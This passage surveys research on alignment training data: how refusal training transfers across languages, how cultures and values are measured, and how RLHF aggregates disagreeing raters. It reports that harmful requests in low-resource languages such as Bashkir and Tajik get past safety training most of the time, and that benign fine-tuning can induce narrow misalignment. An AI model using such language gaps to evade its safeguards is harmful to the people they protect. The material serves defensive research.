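Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each run, which makes the comparison between languages fairer. Averaging their results for the eleven languages left out of each run shows how well refusal transferred. The table gives percentages of harmful answers for seven of the training languages.

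| Training language | In that language | Average in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 |

The model's knowledge of the training language partly explains why training in some languages transfers better than in others. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, the model scored 64% in English and 41% in Lithuanian before the refusal training. But training in Polish transferred better than training in Portuguese, even though the model scored 49% in Polish and 56% in Portuguese. Across the nine languages with a score, the rank correlation between knowledge and successful transfer is only about 0.35. A knowledge test can therefore identify the best and worst training languages, but not rank those in the middle.

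Training in one language also helped with related ones. After training in Spanish, the model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests in Portuguese, but to 18% in Lithuanian and 24% in Latvian. After training in Czech, it gave them to 3.9% of requests in Polish and 10.5% in English. Training in English was better for all these languages except Czech. It even reduced harmful answers in Latvian more than training in Latvian did, though some of those refusals may have been in English.

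### Languages the model barely knows

Even Latvian has more digital text than most languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how often Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests in languages with much less text than Latvian. The resource class in the table is a standard 0-to-5 rating of how much data is available for a language.

| Language | Resource class | Native speakers | Compliance with harmful requests |
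|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

Compliance rises steadily as the resource class falls, while the number of speakers predicts little. Belarusian may have benefited from its similarity to Russian. But similarity to a better-resourced language isn't always enough. Tajik didn't seem to benefit from its similarity to Persian, even though speakers of the two can largely understand each other. Training on Persian may not have carried over because Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses Arabic script. Ivanova didn't test Persian, so this remains a guess.

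Ivanova also studied each language's refusal direction, which is the average difference in the model's activations between harmful and harmless prompts. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance in Belarusian to 1%, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little reliable effect in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. This suggests that training data in one language the model barely knows won't help much in another.

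Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared refusal directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the English one. For each language, they calculated

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English),

where r is a refusal direction and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The share is 100% if the two directions are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. For Twi, Hausa and Amharic, it was below 10% in the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Swahili, it was 27% in Llama but −7% in Mistral, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

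The researchers wrote each harmful prompt in two versions, one a literal translation and the other using local expressions. The two versions produced almost identical directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95, so the language mattered much more than the phrasing. But the study measured activations, not answers, and a model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal mechanism. Ivanova's compliance rates are stronger evidence that the gap affects behavior.

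### A rule for choosing languages

These results favor choosing languages first by how well the model knows them and then by family.

1. Test the model in every language its users are likely to write in, using both ordinary questions and situations that call for the intended behavior.
2. Include English, or whichever language the model knows best.
3. Group the other languages by family and script, and train on the best-known language in each group.
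4. Test the least-known language in each group, and add examples in that language if the behavior fails there.
5. If the model barely understands a language, teach it the language before relying on alignment data.

Translation can help until the last step is complete. Krasnodębska and colleagues had another model translate ordinary requests into English and translate the answers back. This made the smaller model's answers in low-resource languages more fluent and correct, but the larger model gained little.

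The quality of the translated examples also matters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, adding crudely translated data made a content filter for Singapore less accurate. The review also covers evidence that mixing languages in one prompt weakens safety training. Many people in Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation, so the data should include mixed-language prompts. The developer should then retest the languages that already worked, because fine-tuning on a new language can weaken earlier safety training even when every example is harmless.

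### Harms that a translation misses

Translating English examples can't cover harms that English speakers have never heard of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. An American list of dangerous products wouldn't include them, however well it was translated.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognize a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, while a local harm depends on a place's culture or history. For example, to understand the harm in a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the education system has left out. Local harms ranged from 19% of the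 Arabic prompts to 49% of the Filipino ones.

The researchers expanded a sample of these prompts into training data and added it to a larger set of general examples. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT followed by DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over six languages.

| Safety examples | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 26 | about 36 |
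| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Global and local | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training only on local harms worked best for both local and global harms. Local examples may teach a broader lesson because the model can't recognize them from a few obviously dangerous words, but this doesn't explain why the mixed set, which also contained local examples, did no better than global examples alone. With SFT alone, the three sets differed by less than 2 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that local examples don't reduce safety on global harms and may improve it.

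The true rates of harmful answers are probably higher than those in the table, which come from GPT-4's judgments. Native speakers graded a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of harm and rated 30.5% harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful. Developers who add local examples therefore also need people who know the local language and culture to grade the answers.

### How researchers group cultures

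To choose cultures that differ, a developer needs a way to measure the differences. The most common source of data is the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about topics such as religion, family, work and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. Countries with a shared religious or colonial history often land near each other, and the map labels groups such as Protestant Europe and Latin America.

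Cultural distance turns such scores into a single number. A widely used formula, which Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh published in 1988, averages the squared differences between two countries after adjusting for how much each score varies:

distance(a, b) = average over scores i of [ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / variance of score i ].

Suppose two countries differ by 40 points on one score and 10 on another, and each score has a variance of 400. Dividing each squared difference by the variance gives 1,600 / 400 = 4 and 100 / 400 = 0.25, and the square root of their sum is a distance of about 2.1. A developer could use these distances with k-medoids to pick a few countries, but would first have to check that the distances predict transfer, since transfer from one country to another often differs from transfer in the other direction.

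In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that neighboring societies might have copied a custom from each other or inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case treating each society as separate evidence would count the same event several times. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

A standard formula shows how much it can matter. If n cultures all have the same correlation ρ with each other, an average over them is only as reliable as an average over

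n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent cultures. For ten cultures with a correlation of 0.6, that is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. A developer who adds data from ten closely related countries may therefore gain little more than from adding one or two.

George Murdock and Douglas White published the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample in 1969 to try to limit this problem. They grouped the world's well-described societies by shared history and contact, then selected 186 from different groups, favoring those with good records. They also tied each description to a particular place and time so that nobody would combine customs from different centuries. Their method reduces but doesn't eliminate double-counting, since societies in neighboring groups can still share customs.

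A developer can copy the method of grouping cultures by common origin and contact before sampling, which keeps a large family of similar cultures from making up most of the sample. But the developer shouldn't use the 186 societies themselves as training cultures, because most were small and preindustrial, and few of their members lived like the people who now use chatbots.

### How much a country reveals about a person's values

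Maps and distances usually treat a country as a single point. This makes sense only if people within a country are much alike and people in different countries are not. Researchers test this by calculating

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between + variance within).

Taras, Steel and Kirkman's *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) combined 558 studies and found that only about 20% of the variation in cultural values lay between countries. It also cites lower estimates from single survey questions, including one of 4.2% by Geert Hofstede, who popularized national culture scores. The true share between countries is probably somewhat higher than these figures, because people answer the same question differently on different days, and this noise counts as variation within a country.

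Even when differences between countries account for 20% of the variance in a value, people's scores overlap a lot across countries. The typical difference between two people from the same country is then √0.8, or 89%, of the typical difference between two people from different countries. Suppose one country's average is higher than another's by two standard deviations of the country averages. If scores are roughly normal, a random person from the first country will score higher than a random person from the second only 76% of the time. A model that guessed users' values from their country would often be wrong.

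Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They used three sets of surveys, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values linked to autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values, such as obedience and self-restraint, looked like good candidates for part of a shared national culture. For a developer with limited room for cultural training data, questions about obeying parents or following rules are therefore more useful than questions about whether friendship matters.

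These shares can also change over time. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, mass schooling and the internet have made countries more alike while increasing the differences within them. On this view, Fischer and Schwartz would have found larger national differences a few decades earlier. A developer should therefore be careful with old descriptions of a national culture.

Other groupings may work better than countries. Taras and colleagues suggest professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. They also point out that many borders never matched cultures. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Training data with a single set of "Nigerian" values would combine groups with very different traditions.

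### Differences within a community

Surveys measure values in general, but a model has to apply them to particular situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset meant to connect the two. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, at least 150 from each country, completed standard value questionnaires and then chose realistic questions they considered culturally important. For each question, they ranked the values that should guide the answer and wrote a response.

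On the questionnaires, demographic groups within a culture, such as age groups, differed almost as much as whole cultures did. The average gap was 0.306 between groups of the same culture and 0.354 between cultures. Chance probably adds more to the gaps between groups, because each group has fewer respondents than a whole culture. All four cultures are in Asia, and a comparison with Brazil or Sweden might show larger cultural gaps. Even so, interviewing only young people in Seoul would be a poor way to learn about South Korean values.

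The questionnaires barely predicted what people would prioritize in a given situation. When Yao and colleagues used a person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher for a question, they were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities depended heavily on the topic, which a single set of values for a whole culture would not capture. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on questions about personal life choices.

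Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean stressed accurate information, while the Chinese participant stressed social harm and public order. Those reasons could lead to opposite answers to a later question about a true story that might cause panic. A model trained only on the shared answer wouldn't learn which reason to follow.

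Ordinary preference data has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues examined an existing set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which users had chosen between responses and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Training on such choices may mostly teach the model to sound more helpful.

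### Knowing customs and acting on values

A model may correctly answer questions about what people serve at a Sudanese wedding and still give a Sudanese user advice that ignores what matters to them. Tests of cultural knowledge can show whether training on one culture improves a model's answers about another, but they can't show whether the model's behavior reflects a culture's values.

Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, using about 3,200 statements on everyday life in 13 Arab countries, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. They gave a model twelve examples from one country and tested it on the others. The examples were either put in the prompt or used as training data for DITTO, a variant of DPO that trains a model to prefer the examples to its own answers. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked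 one of the three endings. The completion test measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending. They also tried twelve examples each from two Indonesian provinces and the United States. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the examples | Multiple choice, in prompt | Multiple choice, DITTO | Completion, in prompt | Completion, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
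| No examples | 51.7 | 51.7 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3 | 69.2 | 35.8 | 33.2 |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1 | 67.2 | 34.5 | 32.1 |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1 | 67.2 | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| United States | 68.7 | 69.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 |

On multiple choice, foreign examples worked about as well as local ones. Almheiri and colleagues see this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers, but the examples may only have taught the model how to answer this kind of question. Gemma-2, another model in the study, started at 34.6%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and gained 23 points on average from DITTO with twelve examples from a single Arab country. Those examples can't contain much information about the customs of the other twelve countries. When all twelve examples were about food, Gemma-2 gained 28 points.

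On completion, local examples had an advantage only when they appeared in the prompt. With DITTO, the American examples did best. But every completion score in the table was within 3 percentage points of chance, so these differences mean little. Physical distance between countries didn't consistently predict the gains. The study therefore only weakly supports replacing local data with data from elsewhere.

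In CultureLLM (2024), Cheng Li and colleagues try to change a model's values directly by fine-tuning it on data built from answers to value surveys. This is a cheap way to cover many countries. But if questionnaires predict a person's priorities as poorly as they did in Re³Culture, a model could match the survey answers and still give bad advice in a real situation.

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) trains models on simulated social interactions instead. A large model plays two people with private goals in a scene adapted to a culture, so a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Smaller models then learn to continue the conversations and explain what each speaker intends. The researchers tested each model by having it answer 44 World Values Survey questions as 1,000 different people from each of five countries. They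 compared its answers with real survey responses using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and rises as they differ more.

The training reduced the average divergence for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.51. For Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.482 to 0.488. Even before training, though, Qwen was closer to the real answers than Llama was after training. The method can therefore help, but choosing a different model may help more. The test used survey questions, so it doesn't show how the models would advise a user.

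Developers who use models to simulate members of a culture also risk training on a stereotype. Yao and colleagues found that the values models express in these roles vary less than those of real people and generally fit adults aged 18 to 44 better than older adults. They also match what people believe their community expects more closely than what people personally value. If developers then test the trained model with more simulations, they could find that it performs well even if it learned the stereotype.

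### Building the cultural part of the training data

Because many values are widely shared, most alignment examples don't need a separate version for each culture. The developer can reserve culture-specific examples for situations where the right answer plausibly depends on local expectations, and let members of each community choose those situations. In Re³Culture, Singaporean participants picked questions about religion more often than the average for the four cultures, while Chinese participants picked more about family. A developer using one centrally written list would have missed these differences.

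The communities should come from groups with different histories, to limit double-counting, and the participants from each should vary in age, region and class. Each example should record which values the participant ranked highest and why, because the order of the values affects the answer. An AI judge found that 95.3% of the responses in Re³Culture were consistent with the values their writers had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%. The developer should also keep answers that disagree, even before deciding whose view the model should follow.

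The data should also include cases that teach the model not to guess people's values from their language. A man who writes in Vietnamese about his mother's diagnosis may want the family to hear first, or his mother may have told him that she wants to know everything. Two training examples could use the same language and diagnosis but differ in what the mother wants, and so in the right answer. A third could leave out her wishes, so that the model learns to ask about them.

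The developer can test whether the cultural examples transfer by leaving a whole group of related cultures out of training and having people from those cultures grade the model's advice. Leaving out only one culture from the group would make the test too easy, as leaving out only one task from a cluster would have in FLAN. The test should measure the model's knowledge of customs separately from its conduct, since better scores on a quiz about wedding customs wouldn't show that the model gives better advice to couples planning a wedding.

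## Where representative sampling fails for values

Once members of many communities have given their views, a developer has to combine them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like a poll. The developer draws prompts from real traffic, recruits raters who match the population, shows each rater two or more answers to a prompt, and records which one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

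Even a perfectly representative poll can leave a model badly prepared for situations that nobody sampled and for questions on which raters disagree.

### Similar situations that need opposite conduct

A scientist who asks what to do with the data from a finished study should usually keep it so that others can check the results. If an app maker asks the same question about its users' personal data, following the same advice could violate the users' privacy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on the first kind of question harms its answers to the second.

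They built three pairs of contexts. For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples in which some conduct is right and 1,000 test questions where the same conduct would be wrong. An AI judge then removed the training answers it considered misaligned, generally less than 1%. The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the remaining examples. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

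| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Treating men and women equally | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Handling people's private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Advising people on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. It stays narrow, unlike emergent misalignment. The same models gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time on the standard questions Betley and colleagues used, so a developer who ran only a general test would have missed the problem.

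The similarity of the two contexts seems to be part of the cause. Training and test questions produced similar activations in the original models, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers made the model's internal representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings. This is a problem for selection by distance, which would treat the question about app users as covered because a training example lies close to it. The coreset bound assumes that nearby inputs have similar correct answers, but here they have opposite ones. Comparing written descriptions of the values wouldn't solve this either, since Liu and colleagues found that these descriptions barely predict transfer.

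The researchers designed the test questions to mirror the training examples, so the rates in the table show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A smaller effect also appeared with Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. The researchers picked out 391 harmless examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these became more willing to say which group of job applicants to avoid, and the increase was larger than after training on 391 random Dolly examples.

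A representative sample can include both contexts but may still have too few examples from the sensitive one. For privacy, adding 50 good examples from the sensitive context to the 1,000 others brought misalignment back to its original level, while as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce it. Those 50 examples were about 5% of the training set. If questions about private data made up 1% of traffic, a proportional sample of the same size would contain about ten. A developer should therefore ask, for every habit the data teaches, where that habit would be wrong, and add contrasting cases from there whatever their share of traffic. Finding those places is the hard part, and Bakman and colleagues offer no method for it.

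### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

Suppose users often ask whether to take a better job in a distant city or stay near their aging parents. In a representative sample, 60% of raters prefer an answer that leans toward the job, and the other 40% prefer one that leans toward staying. The data records this split correctly, but a model trained to give the answer most likely to win approval will recommend the job every time.

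In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which softens this. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use the standard formula for the result:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward),

where β is higher when the penalty is weaker. A reward model fitted to a 60/40 split gives the two answers a difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training has these effects.

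| β | How often the model recommends the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

The model matches its raters only when β is 1. More data doesn't help, because the reward model has already learned the split correctly.

Matching the raters isn't clearly better, though. The next table shows how many users would get the answer they prefer under four policies.

| Policy | Job-leaning users | Parent-leaning users | All users |
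|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the job | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Recommend it 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Recommend it 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Find out what each user cares about | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying the proportions of the population gives fewer people what they want than always siding with the majority, and it leaves each user's answer to chance. Answering according to each user's own values avoids the conflict completely, but it only works if the model can find out what the user cares about and act on it.

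### Methods that keep track of disagreement

The 50/50 policy is what a max-min objective would choose here. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups by their choices, learn a separate reward model for each group, and train the main model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. They also prove that a single reward model must leave some groups badly served. The minimum gap between a group's own reward model and the pooled one is proportional to

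(how distinctive the group's preferences are) × (1 − the group's share of the feedback).

For equally distinctive groups, shrinking the share from 40% to 5% raises the second factor from 0.60 to 0.95.

An example with movie reviews shows that pooling people's feedback can miss easy compromises. The majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared about tone. Short, positive reviews would have pleased both groups. But the model trained on pooled feedback wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

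The max-min objective has the same weakness as group DRO. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained on different preferences, relates the objective to a weighted average of rewards whose weights are chosen to make that average as low as possible. A group that dislikes every possible answer could therefore receive all the weight, which would benefit nobody. Comparing each group's reward with the best it could get helps here too.

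Distributional preference learning has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The reward model wasn't given information about which standard each rater had used. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, which showed that the raters were applying different standards.

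A developer can be cautious by ranking answers by the low end of their range. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this, the best version preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell by only 2 percentage points. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The cautious rule also comes close to giving a veto to any group with strong objections, which makes sense for questions about weapons but not politics. For the job question, a wide range is more useful as a sign that the model should ask the user what matters to them.

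### Keeping the model able to take the other side

Asking the user is useless if training has removed the model's ability to act on the reply. Dierking and colleagues studied this with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side, then told them to answer from the other.

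With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two topics left out of training. As training continued, they also became less able to take the other side when explicitly told to. The same two changes appeared with DPO and RLHF. When the models failed to take the other side, it was usually because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Outright refusal explained only a small part of the decline.

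This suggests an easy repair. The researchers gave the final Llama models some extra training on questions that asked only which answer expressed which view. The models' ability to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their trained default. Part of the gain may have come from similar wording in the two kinds of question. The original training was also completely one-sided, so a 60/40 sample might do less damage. Even so, a developer who trains a model on contested questions should include some examples that ask it to recognize or argue for the other view, and test whether it still can.

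Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default. The developer sets a target mix of views for contested questions, and training penalizes the model for departing from it. In the job example, if β is 10 and the target is 60/40, then by their formula a penalty ten times as strong as the one that holds the model near its starting point would cut recommendations of the job from 98% to about 68%. In two small tests, the method moved the mix of views toward the target on one value while training raised the reward on another. A survey of a representative sample could supply the target, but someone would still have to decide which questions should get a mix of answers.

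### When the options decide the winner

With three or more possible answers, even the majority's choice can depend on which answers the raters see. Suppose a user wants help writing to a landlord who won't fix the heating. Draft A is blunt, draft B is polite but firm, and draft C is apologetic. Fifty-five percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A would win any head-to-head vote. Borda count, an old voting rule, instead adds up each option's share of the votes against every other option:

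- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45
- C: 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45

B wins because everyone prefers it to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often and the model is flexible enough.

The reason is that the reward model gives each answer a single score, and predicts that raters will prefer A to B with probability

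exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

No set of three scores can reproduce all three results in this example. Raising A's score slightly changes the training loss in proportion to A's total predicted wins minus its total actual wins. At the best fit, this difference is zero for every answer, apart from a small correction for regularization. The scores therefore reproduce each answer's total, which is its Borda score, but not the individual results. The best-fitting scores here are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

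| Comparison | Actual preference | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most of them said the opposite.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank A last. But including C, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from A to B. A's supporters can also exploit this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The scores then become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and A wins.

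Other training methods follow other voting rules. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects Nash learning from human feedback to a rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. That rule would choose A, the draft that 45% of raters like least. A developer who chooses a training method is therefore also choosing how to settle disagreements between raters, even if they don't intend to.

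### What clone-robust training repairs

Because language models write most of the answers that raters compare, many of those answers are nearly identical. Suppose the pool contains many versions of each draft, and raters split evenly between versions of the same draft. A then ranks first by average score if apologetic drafts make up less than 10% of the pool, and B ranks first if they make up more. A model that happens to produce many apologetic drafts would therefore change the winner even though the raters' preferences stayed the same.

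*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method has this flaw and proposes a weighted version. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. In one illustration, an answer in the corner of a square has a weight of 37.5%, and adding a near-copy raises the combined weight of the two only to 42%. The paper also proves that, under this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the learned rewards, as long as each rater's opinions change gradually from one answer to the next.

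Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance scored highest at first, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores. The researchers note that this experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in real datasets.

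The weighting corrects only for duplicates. If the three kinds of letter each take up a third of the space, C has a weight of 33%, well over 10%, and B still wins. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance. "Take the pills with food" and "Don't take the pills with food" are close by most measures of text, but they aren't duplicates, because they give a patient opposite instructions.

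### Small groups with a lot to lose

Proportional samples give small groups little influence, even on questions that matter mostly to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are students from high-income families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, so low-income students may never find out that they could have afforded college.

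Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 50. The average student gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50 = 9.2 points, but 80% of the raters vote against mentioning it. This can happen even with a representative sample, because low-income students may actually be 20% of applicants.

Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the answer with the higher average benefit, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues proved a similar result for a population of only two people. A developer therefore needs information beyond the comparisons, such as an estimate of how much a wrong answer would harm each group. The developer could also ask people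 how strongly they feel, but this rewards exaggeration, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A representative sample may include too few members of a small group to measure what they want. In a survey of 3,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 30 members. If they split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Survey researchers solve this by interviewing extra people from small groups, then giving those groups' responses less weight so that the overall average stays correct. With 400 members, the margin falls to about 5 points.

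Reducing the weight again is right for a survey, but doing it before training brings the group back to 1% of the influence. The developer should keep the group's extra weight on questions where the group bears most of the consequences. Blind users, for example, should have most of the say in how a model describes images for them, but no special say in how it writes code. Rare, dangerous situations also need extra weight, because proportional samples easily miss them. They need expert raters too, since most people won't know what an agent in charge of a hospital's backup power should do.

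### Surface preferences

Even when raters agree, their choices may not show why they agree. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and by coincidence all of them practice family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that the patient values clear explanations or that they like family doctors. The choices fit both conclusions equally well, but the two conclusions lead to different advice when the patient needs a surgeon.

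Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models infer a user's values or surface preferences from the user's choices. They showed each model a series of choices by one user, in which a value always appeared with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swapped the surface features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the harm-avoiding informal agent or the justice-promoting formal one.

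Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value in 30% of cases on average, where random guessing would give 50%. Increasing the number of examples to 40 made no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they mainly struggled to infer the value from the choices.

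Following the surface feature isn't exactly a mistake here, since the examples supported it just as well. The experiment also gave the models examples in a prompt instead of training them, and newer models may behave differently. But it shows why a larger representative sample may not help. If the polite answers among the population's favorite responses are usually also honest, a larger sample will contain the same correlation. The data needs cases that separate the two, such as a blunt honest answer and a polite dishonest one, just as the CoinRun agent needed levels with the coin in a different place.

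### Answers that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that produces the candidates only writes secular replies, religious raters can only pick the one they dislike least.

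To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four responses. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, using the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then scored 21 models' answers to the same prompts.

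Almost all of the models' answers in English fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, a region that contained only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases, and at least one emphasized economic or physical security in 30%. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

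It worked better to ask a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values," which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then trained Llama models to favor each of the four kinds of values in turn. With ordinary candidate responses, the fine-tuned models hardly differed from the originals. With diverse candidates, an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers around 70% to 90% of the time. Diverse candidates from one model also worked much better than ordinary candidates from 21 models. The same AI judge had chosen the preferred answers in the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences but doesn't show whether people would be happier with the result.

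Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so a developer can see where raters split 60/40. A written reason accompanies 44% of the comparisons, which helps separate values from surface preferences.

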